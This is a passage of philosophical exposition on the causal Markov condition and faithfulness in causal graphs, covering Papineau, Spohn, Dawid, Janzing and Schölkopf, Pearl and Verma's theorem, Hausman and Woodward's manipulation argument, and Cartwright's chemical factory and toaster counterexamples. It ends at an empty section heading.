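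Zhang and Spirtes show that, if the Markov condition and minimality hold, a failure of faithfulness can be undetectable only if the true graph contains a triangle, meaning three variables that are all neighbours. The direct influence of one on another must cancel against the route through the third. Even then, measuring another variable can make the failure detectable. Suppose the investigator also records the use of some other contraceptive, which is independent of pill use and affects thrombosis only by preventing pregnancy. In a faithful graph, pregnancy would have to be a collider between the two contraceptives and also between the pill and thrombosis, so arrows from the second contraceptive and from thrombosis would both point into pregnancy. The second contraceptive and thrombosis would then be independent, which contradicts the dependence between them in the data.

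### Causal order as the structure of correlations

Some philosophers have denied that the two readings differ. Papineau attributes to Spohn (2001), Glymour (2004) and his own earlier papers the view that causal order is just the structure in a rich enough set of correlations, where "correlation" covers every kind of probabilistic dependence. Omitting a common cause can make that structure misleading, but adding the missing variable corrects the mistake. The view therefore identifies the true causal order with the one that no further variables would overturn.

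Papineau states and rejects one such definition: A causes B if and only if A and B are correlated, everything correlated with A is correlated with B, and something correlated with B is not correlated with A. Under this definition, rain causes wet pavement because anything correlated with rain is also correlated with wet pavement, while a broken pipe is correlated with wet pavement but not with rain. The definition assumes that every variable has some source of variation independent of its other causes.

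In the pill example this definition gives the wrong answer. Pill use is correlated with pregnancy but not with thrombosis, so pregnancy does not count as a cause of thrombosis, and no additional variable can change that. Papineau grants that exact cancellation would be a freak event that researchers may be entitled to ignore. But anyone who identifies causal order with correlational structure must hold that the two could not possibly differ, and in this example they do. Causes also involve more detail than correlations contain. Papineau points out that "smoking causes cancer", as inferred from correlations, leaves open whether smoking caused the cancer of a particular smoker who had also worked with asbestos.

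The pill objection does not apply to everyone on Papineau's list. Spohn's *Bayesian Nets Are All There Is To Causal Dependence* (2001) requires causes to precede their effects and does not rely on faithfulness. It defines a variable's direct causes as the smallest set of earlier variables given which it is independent of all the other earlier ones. For thrombosis, the earlier variables are pill use and pregnancy. Thrombosis depends on each of them given the other, so both are direct causes, and the definition yields the true graph. It also gives the right answer for the bomb and the bell. If the Markov condition and minimality hold, the time order is known and every combination of values has positive probability, the definition picks out exactly the true parents. Cancellation is therefore a counterexample to the view that correlations alone fix causal order, but not to the view that correlations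 and time order together fix it.

The inclusion of Glymour also needs qualifying, since Papineau cites a 2004 review. Spohn reads the 1993 book by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines as leaving causation undefined, much as statistics leaves probability undefined, and as making the Markov condition an axiom about causation.

Spohn's argument for going further starts from the way the three answer counterexamples: whenever a causal graph violates the Markov condition, they find a more detailed graph that satisfies it. Spohn finds this convincing in the cases they discuss, except for quantum mechanics, and asks why it should always work. If causation were independent of these graphs, the constant success would be unexplained luck. Spohn concludes that we accept something as a cause only if it appears as one in a suitably refined graph, and that this is what we mean by causation.

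The problem with this definition is that it depends on the chosen variables. If the leading man falls ill slightly before the leading lady and the food is not among the variables, his illness counts as a direct cause of hers. Spohn accepts this, and says that what is actually a cause depends on a graph of all the variables needed to describe reality, together with fully informed probabilities. Spohn admits that such a graph is ill-defined and speculative, and presents the thesis as a claim about knowledge, not metaphysics. Cartwright (2017), in *Big Systems Versus Stocky Tangles*, doubts that scientific inquiry is heading towards any such set of variables. Cartwright sees different disciplines producing more and more unrelated sets of concepts, even for the same aspect of the same problem, and does not expect fundamental physics to unify them, because its concepts leave out most of the causes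 that people act on. If Cartwright is right, Spohn's definition identifies causes only relative to a choice of variables.

### Causal order beneath the correlations

Papineau defines the direction of causation using equations with independent noise terms. Suppose that weight W and anxiety A are independent and both raise blood pressure H, so that H = W + A + noise. Rearranging this equation can make weight and anxiety depend on blood pressure, but the noise terms in the rearranged equations are mixtures of the original ones, so they are no longer independent of each other. On Papineau's definition, X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in an ordered system of deterministic laws whose noise terms are independent. Variables governed by such laws therefore satisfy the Markov condition. They usually satisfy faithfulness too, except when influences happen to cancel, as in the pill example.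 The pill still causes thrombosis in that example because it is an ancestor of thrombosis in the laws. Spohn had doubted in 2001 that anyone had a workable theory of deterministic causation on which to base the Markov condition, and Papineau's definition is an attempt to supply one.

However, the complete-graph argument applies to equations as well as to probabilities. For any distribution and any order of the variables, there are equations with independent noise that generate it. Suppose that weight, anxiety and the noise in blood pressure are normally distributed with variance 1. The following equations, with independent normal noise, produce exactly the same distribution:

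H = noise (variance 3)

A = H/3 + noise (variance 2/3)

W = H/2 − A/2 + noise (variance 1/2)

In this system, blood pressure causes anxiety, and both cause weight. The coefficients differ from those obtained by just rearranging the equations, and this difference keeps the noise independent.

Papineau acknowledges that people can sometimes contrive such systems. He proposes to exclude them for one of three reasons, with details to follow in a forthcoming book: their equations are not genuine laws, they do not fit into larger systems of the same kind, or they confuse macroscopic with microscopic quantities. Fitting into a larger system cannot be enough, because the same construction works for any larger set of variables. So the definition relies heavily on which equations count as laws and which noise terms correspond to something real. In the true system, the noise in blood pressure stands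 for its other causes, such as salt in the diet. In the reversed system, the noise in anxiety is a combination of anxiety, weight and those other causes of blood pressure. This difference seems a good reason to reject the reversed system, but it depends on the physical sources of variation, which the distribution does not contain. Papineau's definition therefore supports the causal reading without reducing it to the distributional one.

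### Arrows that need a separate causal assumption

On a more cautious view, arrows have no causal meaning until someone gives them one. Dawid (2010) argues in *Beware of the DAG!* that drawing causal conclusions from independences in observational data needs more explicit justification than it usually gets, and that formal causal language should be kept separate from intuitive causal assumptions. Dawid uses the term "reification" for treating a feature of the notation, such as an arrow, as a feature of the world.

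Dawid's approach expresses causal claims as statements about different regimes, using an extra variable that records whether the system was left alone or someone intervened. In the pavement example without the season, it rains on 20% of days. If nobody intervenes, the probability that it has rained is 71% on a day when the pavement is wet. If someone hoses the pavement every day, it is always wet, but the probability of rain is still 20%. The probability of rain given a wet pavement therefore depends on the regime, while the probability of slipping given a wet pavement does not depend on it, provided that hosed pavements are as slippery as rained-on ones. Neither claim follows from how often rain, wet pavements and slipping occur together when nobody intervenes, but an experiment can test both.

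On this view, the graph that PC finds in the pill example is accurate as a record of independences. The mistake is to assume further that thrombosis would be equally common if pregnancy were prevented in some other way, which a trial could refute. The trial would have to intervene on pregnancy, because one that assigned pills at random would find no effect on thrombosis. That result is also awkward for philosophers who define causes by what happens under intervention. The best known of them, James Woodward, calls the pill a "contributing" cause but not a "total" one. Papineau cites Michael Strevens's objection that Woodward's definitions still have to assume that certain other interventions are free of such cancellation.

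Papineau also objects that the idea of an intervention already depends on causation. Parents' choice of school, for example, is not an intervention in the required sense, because wealthy parents are more likely to choose expensive schools and wealth also affects exam results. An intervention would have to be uncorrelated with the other causes of exam results, and to check that we must know what those causes are. This objection targets Woodward and Pearl. Dawid can avoid much of it, because he can describe a regime as a procedure, such as assigning children to schools by lottery, without using the word "cause". The further assumption that results from that regime carry over to another still needs a defence.

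The formal differences are small. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, describes Dawid's framework as compatible in many respects with causal graphs, and Spohn considered Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines's treatment of interventions essentially equivalent to his own proposal from the 1970s. The disagreement is about what justifies the assumptions. Dawid wants investigators to state and defend them case by case, which is the safer policy for anyone acting on the output of a search. Spohn and Papineau want to know why such assumptions should ever hold, and Dawid's separation of language from assumptions does not address that.

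### A Markov condition for single objects

A distribution describes many cases, but people also infer causes from one. A teacher who finds the same unusual paragraph in two essays concludes that one student copied from the other or that both copied from a third text. Janzing and Schölkopf extend the Markov condition to inferences of this kind. They describe each object as a string of zeros and ones, and define the complexity K(x) of a string as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The information that two strings share is the number of bits saved by compressing them together:

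I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

This and the equations below hold up to a constant that does not depend on the strings. Two strings are independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither helps compress the other. The algorithmic Markov condition requires each string to be independent of its non-descendants given the shortest compressed version of its parents.

Similarity alone is not enough to indicate a causal link. If two people each write down the same 1,000 binary digits, they seem to have conferred. But if the digits are those of π, a short program can produce them, so the strings share almost no information and coincidence is a reasonable explanation. The inference also depends on what one already knows. Two unrelated people have very similar genomes because both are human, so only similarity beyond what humans generally share suggests that they are relatives.

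Janzing and Schölkopf compare two situations in which an observer finds two long, identical strings. If each pair of digits is a separate draw from one distribution, the digits are statistically dependent, and the usual principle requires a causal explanation. If each string is a single draw, the distribution might give probability 1 to that pair of strings. Quantities that never vary are statistically independent, so the usual principle then requires no explanation. The algorithmic condition requires one in both situations. In the second, the explanation might be that the same engineer designed the machines that produced the strings. The algorithmic condition therefore concerns how objects came about, even when there is no meaningful distribution.

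But the condition does not determine the direction of causation either. K(x, y) equals K(x) plus the complexity of y given the compressed x, and also K(y) plus the complexity of x given the compressed y. As with probabilities, a complete graph in any order satisfies the condition.

Janzing and Schölkopf apply the same idea to the mechanisms to choose between directions. A causal graph is acceptable only if the distributions of each variable given its parents share no information with one another. Suppose X takes two values with equal probability, and Y is normally distributed around 8 or 12, depending on X, with standard deviation 1. If X causes Y, these two parts of the description are unrelated. If Y causes X, the first part is a distribution of Y with two humps, and the second gives the probability of each value of X for a given Y. The two values of X are equally likely when Y is 10, halfway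 between the humps, and how steeply their probabilities change around that point depends on the distance between the humps and their width. This match would be a coincidence if the two parts were set independently, so the graph Y → X is not acceptable, even though both graphs satisfy the Markov condition and faithfulness.

K cannot be computed in general, so in practice Janzing and Schölkopf have to use computable substitutes. They also leave open how much shared information counts as significant. They derive the algorithmic Markov condition from a model in which a short program computes each string from its parents and an independent extra input, but they treat the independence of the mechanisms themselves as a first principle. In the pill example, the pill's effect on pregnancy has exactly the size needed for cancellation, so anyone who knows the equation for thrombosis can calculate it.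 If the coefficients were long, arbitrary numbers, the true graph's mechanisms would share a great deal of information, and the principle would reject that graph unless the investigator had grounds to believe that something had adjusted one mechanism to the other.

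## The argument that the Markov condition follows from independent noise and separate mechanisms

The usual defence of the causal Markov condition assumes less than Janzing and Schölkopf's principle that the mechanisms in a causal graph share no information. The condition follows as a theorem if the influences left out of the graph are statistically independent of one another and there are no causal cycles. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defend the condition differently, arguing that anyone who thinks of causes as means of changing their effects already accepts it.

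### Structural causal models

The theorem concerns structural causal models. Pearl and Dechter (1996), in *Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, build such a model from four ingredients:

- the variables of interest, X₁, …, Xₙ;
- a noise term for each of them, U₁, …, Uₙ, which stands for everything else that affects the variable;
- a probability distribution over the noise terms;
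- one function for each variable, Xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Uᵢ).

The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the noise. The causal graph has an arrow to each variable from every other variable that appears in its function.

The theatre example fits this form. Let U_food, U_man and U_lady be numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The food is tainted if U_food is below 0.1. The leading man is ill if U_man is below 0.8 on a night when the food is tainted, or below 0.1 on any other night. The leading lady's equation is the same, with U_lady in place of U_man. These equations reproduce all the probabilities in the example. U_man combines the man's lunch, his general health and anything else that affects whether he falls ill.

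Pearl and Dechter add that equations of this form are a causal theory only if each one is autonomous, meaning that an outside intervention changes some equations and leaves the others as they were. For example, giving the leading man an emetic replaces his equation with "ill" and leaves the lady's unchanged.

### The theorem on three variables

Pearl and Dechter call a model Markovian if its variables can be listed so that each equation uses only earlier ones, which rules out cycles, and if its noise terms are jointly independent, so that knowing any number of them reveals nothing about the rest. They credit a 1991 paper by Pearl and Verma with the theorem that every Markovian model produces a distribution that satisfies the Markov condition for its graph.

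In the theatre example, the only independence to prove is that the two illnesses are independent given the state of the food. The proof takes four steps:

1. U_food alone settles the state of the food, and U_food and U_man together settle whether the man is ill.
2. Because the noise terms are jointly independent, U_lady is independent of the pair (U_food, U_man). It is therefore independent of anything calculated from that pair, including the state of the food and the man's health taken together.
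3. On a night when the food is tainted, the lady is ill exactly when U_lady is below 0.8. That has probability 0.8 whether the man is ill or well. On any other night the threshold is 0.1, and again the man's health makes no difference.
4. So P(lady | food, man) = P(lady | food), and the joint probability is P(food) × P(man | food) × P(lady | food).

With more variables, the same reasoning applies to each one in causal order. The earlier variables are functions of earlier noise terms, and the variable's own noise is independent of those terms, so its distribution given the earlier variables depends only on its parents. This gives the factorization form of the Markov condition, which is equivalent to the other two forms. The proof does not restrict the functions or the distribution of any single noise term.

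The theorem also does not rely on autonomy, so it holds for the backwards system in which blood pressure causes anxiety and both cause weight, since that system's noise terms are independent too. Deriving the *causal* Markov condition requires the further premise that the equations describe the mechanisms that produced the data.

### What goes wrong when noise terms are correlated

Suppose a cold is going round the company on 20% of the nights when the food is good. Each actor independently catches the cold with probability 0.5 when it is going round, and nobody falls ill for any other reason on good-food nights. Each actor is still ill on 10% of good-food nights, but both are ill on 5% of them (0.2 × 0.25). If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 1%.

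If the investigator leaves the cold out, it becomes part of both U_man and U_lady, which are then correlated. The second step of the proof fails, and so does the proof's conclusion. On a night when the food is good, the man's chance of illness is 10%, but it rises to 50% once the manager hears that the lady is ill. The food no longer screens off one illness from the other, and PC would keep a spurious edge between them.

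Pearl and Dechter remedy this by adding a dummy variable to the graph as a common parent of the two correlated noise terms. In path analysis, researchers do the same with a curved two-headed arrow. If the investigator identifies the cold and adds it as a variable, the remaining noise terms are independent and the Markov condition holds for the larger graph.

Independent noise is sufficient for the Markov condition but not necessary. If the man could also infect the lady directly, the graph would join every pair of variables and imply no independences, so the condition would hold however strongly the noise terms were correlated. With correlated noise, though, the jump from 10% to 50% would reflect both infection and shared exposure, and an investigator who attributed it all to infection would overestimate the effect of keeping the man at home.

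### What the theorem assumes about the physical process

The theorem cannot fail as mathematics, but a real process may not fit it. Anyone who applies it to data assumes the following:

- There are no causal cycles. If prices affect sales and sales affect prices, the variables have no causal order. Pearl and Dechter point out that the joint distribution of such a system does not break down into one term for each variable given its parents.
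- The graph includes every common cause of two variables in it. An omitted one, like the cold, enters two noise terms.
- The noise terms are independent in other respects too. If the manager keeps records only for nights when someone's illness cancelled the performance, then on those nights a healthy leading man makes it more likely that the lady was ill, even if the food was good and no cold was about. The selection has conditioned on a collider.
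- The units are independent draws from the same process. The theorem describes the probabilities for one night or one patient, and investigators estimate these from many. Two quantities that drift slowly over time often look correlated even if the drifts are independent, because a hundred successive readings contain far less information than a hundred separate draws.
- No variable is tied to another by definition. An exam's total mark depends on the mark for its first part, but as a matter of arithmetic. No separate mechanism sets the total, and nobody could change the first mark while holding the total and all the other marks fixed.

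### Whether independent noise restates the conclusion

Critics can object that the theorem assumes what it claims to prove. Suppose we add the noise terms to the graph as variables. They have no parents and do not cause one another, so the causal Markov condition for this larger graph requires them to be jointly independent, which is the theorem's premise. The condition holds automatically for the other variables, because a variable that is completely determined by its parents is independent of everything else once they are known. Drouet (2008) sets out the standard proof of this for deterministic systems in *Is determinism more favorable than indeterminism for the causal Markov condition?* All the theorem's claims about probability therefore rest on the assumption that causally unconnected influences are independent. Someone who doubts that assumption for measured variables has the same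 reason to doubt it for unmeasured ones.

One reply is that the premise and conclusion concern different variables. The premise is that unmeasured outside influences are unconditionally independent of one another, while the conclusion is that many conditional independences hold among the measured variables, such as that slipping is independent of the season once we know whether the pavement is wet. Independent noise is also a stronger claim than the Markov condition for the measured variables, as the case of direct infection shows, so it cannot be a mere restatement of that condition.

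A further reply is that an investigator can examine the premise without first knowing which independences hold, by asking what else affects each variable and whether any of those things also affects another variable. An experiment can also make the premise partly true. Suárez and San Pedro (2008), in *Causal Markov, Robustness and the Quantum Correlations*, report that the philosopher Daniel Steel regards controlled experiments as one way to secure the independence that the theorem needs.

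The charge seems right about foundations but wrong about practice. The theorem gives no reason to believe that unconnected influences are always independent, and a sceptic about Reichenbach's principle can consistently reject the theorem's premise. Papineau avoids this gap by treating independent noise as part of what causation is. In practice, though, the theorem helps by reducing many claims that are hard to judge to a single kind of claim that people often know something about.

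### Whether the condition needs determinism

Since the functions in a structural causal model involve no chance, the theorem might seem to support the Markov condition only for deterministic systems. Many alleged counterexamples do involve irreducible chance. In 2005 Steel argued that determinism makes no difference. The example was a "quantum car", which starts with probability 0.85 when the driver turns the key, where nothing in nature settles the outcome beforehand. Let Key be 1 if the driver turns the key and 0 otherwise, and write

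Start = U × Key

where U is 1 with probability 0.85 and 0 otherwise. U does not stand for a hidden cause. It only records how the chance process turns out. The proof still works, because it relies on U being independent of the other noise terms and not on what U represents.

Drouet accepts the theorem but not Steel's description of it. Steel claims that an acyclic system satisfies the Markov condition whenever its exogenous variables are independent, whether or not the system is deterministic. In standard usage, an exogenous variable is an observable feature of the system with no causes within it, and U is not one. Under that definition, Steel's claim is false. In Cartwright's example of a chemical factory, a single chance event yields both a chemical and a pollutant. The system has only one exogenous variable, so the independence requirement is trivially met, yet the Markov condition fails.

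When one chance event produces two effects, it enters the equations for both, so their noise terms are correlated. Steel's version of the theorem shows that chance does not undermine the Markov condition if each effect has its own chance process. Cartwright and defenders of the condition disagree about whether each effect does, which is a question about physics.

Drouet finds one sense in which determinism helps. Cartwright had complained that the usual noise terms put measurement errors, omitted causes and real chance "in one heap". Drouet gives each its own error term and allows the errors of one variable to be correlated with one another, as long as the groups of errors for different variables are independent. A quantum car has one more error term than an otherwise identical ordinary car. If the quantum car's groups are independent, so are the ordinary car's, because dropping a term cannot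 create a dependence. The reverse does not hold, since the extra term may be correlated with another variable's errors. Drouet admits that this advantage is narrow. The comparison covers two systems that differ only in whether chance is involved, and it leaves open how often the extra term makes the groups dependent.

### Hausman and Woodward's argument from manipulation

If the theorem rests on an assumption about unconnected influences, a defender of the Markov condition would like independent support for it. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, look for that support in what we mean by causation. They argue that anyone who thinks people can use causes to manipulate their effects is implicitly committed to the condition.

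Their key notion is modularity, the idea that each equation describes a separate mechanism. If someone intervenes to set some of the variables, at least within a certain range of values, the equations for all the other variables must stay the same. An intervention on X here means a way of setting X that affects other variables only through X, as the emetic does with the leading man's illness. Suárez and San Pedro list three further premises: all common causes are in the graph, every correlation has a causal explanation, and there are causes outside the graph that can serve as interventions.

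To prove the Markov condition from these premises, take two variables X and Y, where X does not cause Y. Kitajima (北島), in *ベイジアンネットワーク、共通原因、そして因果的マルコフ条件* (the title means "Bayesian networks, common causes and the causal Markov condition"), divides the argument according to whether X has parents. Informally, it runs as follows:

1. If X has no parents in the graph, then Y does not cause X, and the two have no common cause. Every correlation has a causal explanation, so X and Y must be independent.
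2. If X has parents, consider cases in which those parents have the same values. Any variation left in X comes from causes outside the graph.
3. Those outside causes do not influence Y by any other route and share no causes with Y. They therefore vary X just as an intervention would.
4. X does not cause Y, so by modularity an intervention on X leaves the probabilities for Y as they were.
5. The probabilities for Y are therefore the same whatever the value of X, once we hold X's parents fixed.

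In the theatre example, this means looking only at nights when the food is good. The leading man is still ill on some of them, perhaps because of his lunch. His lunch affects the lady's health no differently than giving him an emetic would. If she were ill more often on the nights when he was ill, then making him ill would seem to be a way of making her ill, and his illness would be a cause of hers.

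Cartwright criticised the argument at length in 2002, and Hausman and Woodward restated it in two 2004 papers. *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* concedes that Cartwright's comments exposed gaps, and reconstructs the central argument. *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* argues that a violation of the condition would upset two widely shared expectations: that correlations do not arise spontaneously, and that the dependences we see without intervening are related in certain ways to those we see when we intervene.

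### The step from interventions to ordinary variation

That expectation about interventions is the part of the proof most open to objection. Modularity describes what happens when someone sets X and overrides its usual causes, whereas the Markov condition describes a system in which nobody has intervened. To derive the Markov condition from modularity, Hausman and Woodward need the third step above, that variation in X from outside the graph behaves as an intervention would.

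In the earlier example, a cause produces X and Y together by one chance event. If someone brought about X by some other means, the probability of Y would not change, so modularity holds. People could still manipulate both effects through their common cause, so manipulability holds too. But when nobody intervenes, X and Y stay correlated after we hold their cause fixed, because the same chance event produces both, and this violates the Markov condition.

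Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, argues that the proof is invalid. Steel reached the same conclusion that year, partly because modularity concerns interventions that cut a variable off from its usual causes. Hausman and Woodward can exclude the chance event by insisting that every correlation has a causal explanation, meaning that common causes always screen off their effects from one another. But a critic who believes in such chance events would not accept this. Hausman and Woodward also doubt that indeterministic by-products typically violate the condition, which is a claim about how the world works and not about the concept of causation.

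### Steel's weaker conclusion

Steel also pointed out that even a valid version of the argument would not establish the full Markov condition. The argument concludes that X is independent of each of its non-effects separately, given X's parents, but the condition requires X to be independent of all of them jointly, given those parents. Kitajima notes that Hausman and Woodward define the condition in both ways on consecutive pages, under the same name.

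Kitajima works through Steel's counterexample, in which three two-valued variables A, B and C have no causal connections. A has its first value with probability 1/2, B with probability 2/5 and C with probability 5/16. Any two of them are independent, but when A and B both have their first values, the probability that C does too is 5/32, half its unconditional probability. The graph without arrows therefore satisfies the pairwise version of the condition but violates the full condition.

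If two fair coins are tossed and a bell rings when they match, any two of the three outcomes are independent. A causal search that relied on the pairwise version would therefore accept a graph in which nothing causes the bell to ring.

The full version can fail even when every variable has a neighbour. Kitajima shows this by adding a fourth variable D as a common cause of A, B and C, and giving the three effects the same joint probabilities for each value of D. The pairwise version still holds and the full one still fails. Kitajima then proves that, when every variable has at least one neighbour, it would be enough to show that each variable with parents is independent of all its non-effects together, given those parents, and that every correlated pair has a causal explanation. Hausman and Woodward would therefore need a form of modularity in which an intervention on X leaves the *joint*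 probabilities of X's non-effects unchanged.

A stronger form of modularity can easily include the Markov condition it is meant to support. Pearl's version requires that the probability of each variable given its parents stay the same under interventions on other variables. *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* proves this equivalent to a formula that predicts the results of interventions by deleting the terms for the intervened variables from the Markov factorization. Without an intervention, no terms are deleted, so the formula is the Markov factorization itself. Pearl's version is useful for building a causal graph, which people can do by checking one variable and its parents at a time, but it cannot independently support the Markov condition.

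### Cartwright's toaster

Cartwright also objects that many causal systems are not modular. *Modularity* (Cartwright 2001) focuses on the version of modularity in which every effect has a cause of its own that can vary independently of the other effects' special causes. The counterexample is a toaster. When the sensor gets hot enough, it expands and completes a circuit, a catch releases a lever, and the lever moves the rack that holds the toast. The rack is bolted to the lever and moves exactly as the lever does, and no further cause affects the rack alone. Cartwright denies that the bolts are such a cause, because they explain why the toaster obeys its causal laws and are not among the causes operating under those laws.

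Cartwright also asks whether someone could build a bomb that nobody can defuse. Its parts might work only in a vacuum, inside a casing that no one can open without affecting every part at once. If causation requires modularity, either such a bomb cannot exist or its parts do not cause one another to move, and neither seems plausible.

A defender can answer that someone could unbolt the rack, disabling one mechanism and leaving the rest of the toaster alone. This reply relies on another version of modularity, which requires that a slightly different system with one law changed be possible. Cartwright does not object to talk of possible laws, but sees no reason to suppose that the right alternatives always exist. The unbolting reply works well for toasters, which are built from separable parts, but it is much less clear that it works for a cell or an economy.

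Whichever side is right, the toaster is not a counterexample to the Markov condition. Given the position of the lever, the position of the rack does not vary, so it is independent of everything else. In a structural causal model, the rack's noise term is constant, and a constant is independent of any other variable. Cartwright's definition of a modular system requires both independent noise and that no noise term be always zero, but Pearl and Verma's theorem requires only the independence. Her example therefore counts against Hausman and Woodward's argument for the condition, which requires every variable to have outside causes that can act as interventions, but not against the theorem.

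### A test for causation or a part of its meaning

Cartwright's *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two* (2002) rejects only part of Hausman and Woodward's article. In the 2007 reprint, Cartwright separates two of the article's theses. Cartwright accepts that an equation states a true causal law if it stays the same when people intervene on its independent variables, and values this as a method for testing causal claims. But Cartwright opposes the thesis that our concept of a causal law implies that people can manipulate each effect separately.

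Cartwright's diagnosis, which comes from the philosopher Arthur Fine, is that advocates of modularity confuse a condition that makes causal claims easy to test with what makes them true. The 2006 paper applies this to the premise of the proof. Cartwright argues that the premise requires only that a relation that passes a certain test is causal, not that people can use causes to manipulate effects.

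Moreover, such tests do not need modularity. Suppose a training programme raises teachers' knowledge by 2 points and their pupils' marks by 1.6. If the programme affects marks only through knowledge, each point of knowledge adds 0.8 marks. If it also improves teachers' morale, which adds 0.6 marks, each point of knowledge adds (1.6 − 0.6)/2 = 0.5. Modularity amounts to assuming that the contribution by other routes is zero. But an investigator has to know that it is zero, just as she would otherwise have to know that it is 0.6. Zero is often easier to justify, for example when a lottery decides who gets a drug and nobody knows what they received. That is a good reason to look for modular systems, but it does not show that all causal systems are modular.

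### What remains of the argument

Hausman and Woodward's argument, once repaired to cover sets of variables, establishes that the Markov condition holds if the variation that remains in each variable after we fix its parents acts like an intervention. It does not show that the Markov condition is part of the concept of causation, because someone can believe that causes are means to their effects, accept modularity, and still hold that one chance event sometimes produces two effects.

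The manipulation argument assumes that noise acts like an intervention on one variable. Such noise is unconnected with the noise in the other variables, so the assumption is close to the premise of Pearl and Verma's theorem. The two defences of the Markov condition therefore support each other less than they seem to. The manipulation argument does help explain why the premise is so natural. People learn about causes largely by changing one thing at a time, and when they succeed, they have found the kind of variation the premise requires.

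The premise of independent noise is safest for variables that are randomized. If a trial assigns birth control pills by lottery, the noise in pill use is the lottery, which has no connection with anything else that affects pregnancy or thrombosis. But the lottery does not make the noise in pregnancy independent of the noise in thrombosis. Smoking, for example, may affect both, so a researcher who wants to treat those two noise terms as independent has to measure smoking or find a reason to rule it out as a common cause.

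## Ordinary cases where the Markov condition seems to fail

The theorem about independent noise covers only systems in which the influences outside the graph are statistically independent, so critics have looked for systems where they are dependent. Entangled particles are the hardest cases, but philosophers have also proposed many everyday ones, involving things like pool balls, factories and bread. In some of these, the effects of a common cause seem to remain dependent even conditional on that cause. In others, the causes behave as the condition requires, and the dependence comes from how investigators put their sample together.

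### Colliding balls

The philosopher Wesley Salmon claimed in 1984 that some common causes do not screen off their effects, and called the pattern an interactive fork. Spirtes and colleagues discuss a version of his pool example. A cue ball strikes two balls that lie side by side, each lined up with its own corner pocket. One variable records whether there was a collision, and two others record whether each ball dropped. Suppose that 20% of collisions sink both balls, 10% sink only the left, 10% sink only the right and 60% sink neither. After a collision, the right ball drops with probability 30%, but if we learn that the left ball dropped, this rises to 67% (0.2/0.3). The collision is their common cause, but it does not screen off one drop from the other, even though neither ball pushes the other in.

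Spirtes and colleagues reply that "a collision" describes the cause too vaguely. The exact momentum of the cue ball at impact determines what both balls do, so once we know it, learning what the left ball did gives us no more information about the right. They compare this to a common problem in data analysis, in which an investigator uses a stand-in for the real cause or merges several of its values into one. The three recorded variables violate the Markov condition even though the mechanism satisfies it. PC would connect every pair of these variables and orient none of the edges, and all six graphs that this output represents contain a spurious arrow between the two balls.

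In a 1988 example from the philosopher Davis, the Markov condition seems to fail because the example omits an intermediate step. A television has an unreliable switch, but when the set does come on, it produces both sound and picture. So even if we know that the switch is on, hearing the sound makes a picture more probable. The missing variable is whether the circuit closed, which screens off the sound from the picture.

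### Cartwright's chemical factory

Nancy Cartwright designed an example that rules out both replies by stipulation. A factory makes a chemical for treating sewage by an irreducibly random process. Each run yields the chemical with probability 0.8, and it yields a pollutant in exactly the same runs, so the probability of getting both is also 0.8. If the process screened off the chemical from the pollutant, that probability would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and 16% of runs would produce the chemical without the pollutant, but none do.

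Here the mechanism itself violates the condition, since the graph is complete and the sample is ordinary. A search with PC would also go badly wrong if the records included days when the factory was idle. The chemical and the pollutant always occur together, so the value of one determines the value of the other. The process is then independent of each one given the other, so PC deletes both true edges and keeps only the false one, between the chemical and the pollutant. If the sensors in the two tanks sometimes err independently, these independences disappear and PC keeps all three edges.

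*A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation* (Gebharter and Retzlaff, 2020) surveys attempts to reconcile the factory example with the Markov condition. Hausman and Woodward suggested that the example omits a step, as in the television case. The active factory triggers a reaction with probability 0.8, and the reaction always produces both substances. Cartwright answered that the example contains no such step. A defender could also suppose a second, hidden common cause. Gerhard Schurz objects that a hidden cause should keep the two substances correlated when the factory is idle, and they are not. This objection seems weak, because an impurity in the raw materials might decide whether the reaction succeeds but have no effect when the factory is idle. Neither substance then appears, and two quantities that never vary are independent whatever their causes. The example excludes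 a hidden cause only because Cartwright stipulates that there is none.

One substance does not cause the other either. Gebharter and Retzlaff point out that pouring the chemical into its tank would not make the pollutant appear in the other tank.

### Whether chance of this kind exists outside quantum physics

Clark Glymour objected that no one has found a factory like Cartwright's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Reichenbach's principle, the force of this objection depends on what sort of claim the principle makes. If the principle is meant as a conceptual truth about causation, a coherent imaginary factory is enough to refute it, but if it is a generalisation about the actual world, Cartwright needs a real factory. Her example therefore counts against Hausman and Woodward's argument from manipulation, but it gives an investigator with medical data much less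 reason to doubt the Markov condition.

A breaking brick looks like a more realistic case. A 2 kg brick falls on a sharp edge and splits in two. Suppose chance alone determines where it cracks, and that one piece weighs 1.2 kg with probability 0.1. Mass is conserved, so the other piece weighs 0.8 kg whenever the first weighs 1.2 kg. The two events therefore occur together with probability 0.1, whereas the probability would be 0.01 if they were independent. Only an earlier event that determined where the brick would crack could screen off one weight from the other, and by assumption there is no such event.

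The weak point is the assumption that the brick cracks by chance. As the encyclopedia entry notes, classical physics has no processes that combine chance with conservation laws. Quantum mechanics does, on some interpretations, and the usual example is the decay of a particle into two parts. The natural view of the brick is that the crack depends on unmeasured details of the impact and the material, as in the pool ball case.

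Spirtes and colleagues also argue that if people gave up the condition everywhere, experiments would lose their point, because a dependence between treatment and outcome in a randomized trial would never call for a causal explanation. They see no plausible weaker principle to replace it. If we kept only the claim that a variable's direct causes screen it off from its more remote causes, a remote cause with even the slightest influence would have to be independent of the variable given its direct causes, while something with no influence on the variable could still be dependent on it.

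Both points are reasons not to abandon the condition entirely, but Cartwright does not need to do that. A critic can reject it just for cases where one chance event produces several effects, and still accept it for a trial whose lottery has nothing to do with how patients recover. Spirtes and colleagues have a stronger argument when they ask for examples of macroscopic systems in which the condition fails, and for a reason to think that the systems scientists study are like them. Neither the factory nor the brick meets that demand.

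### Modelling a dependence that is not causal

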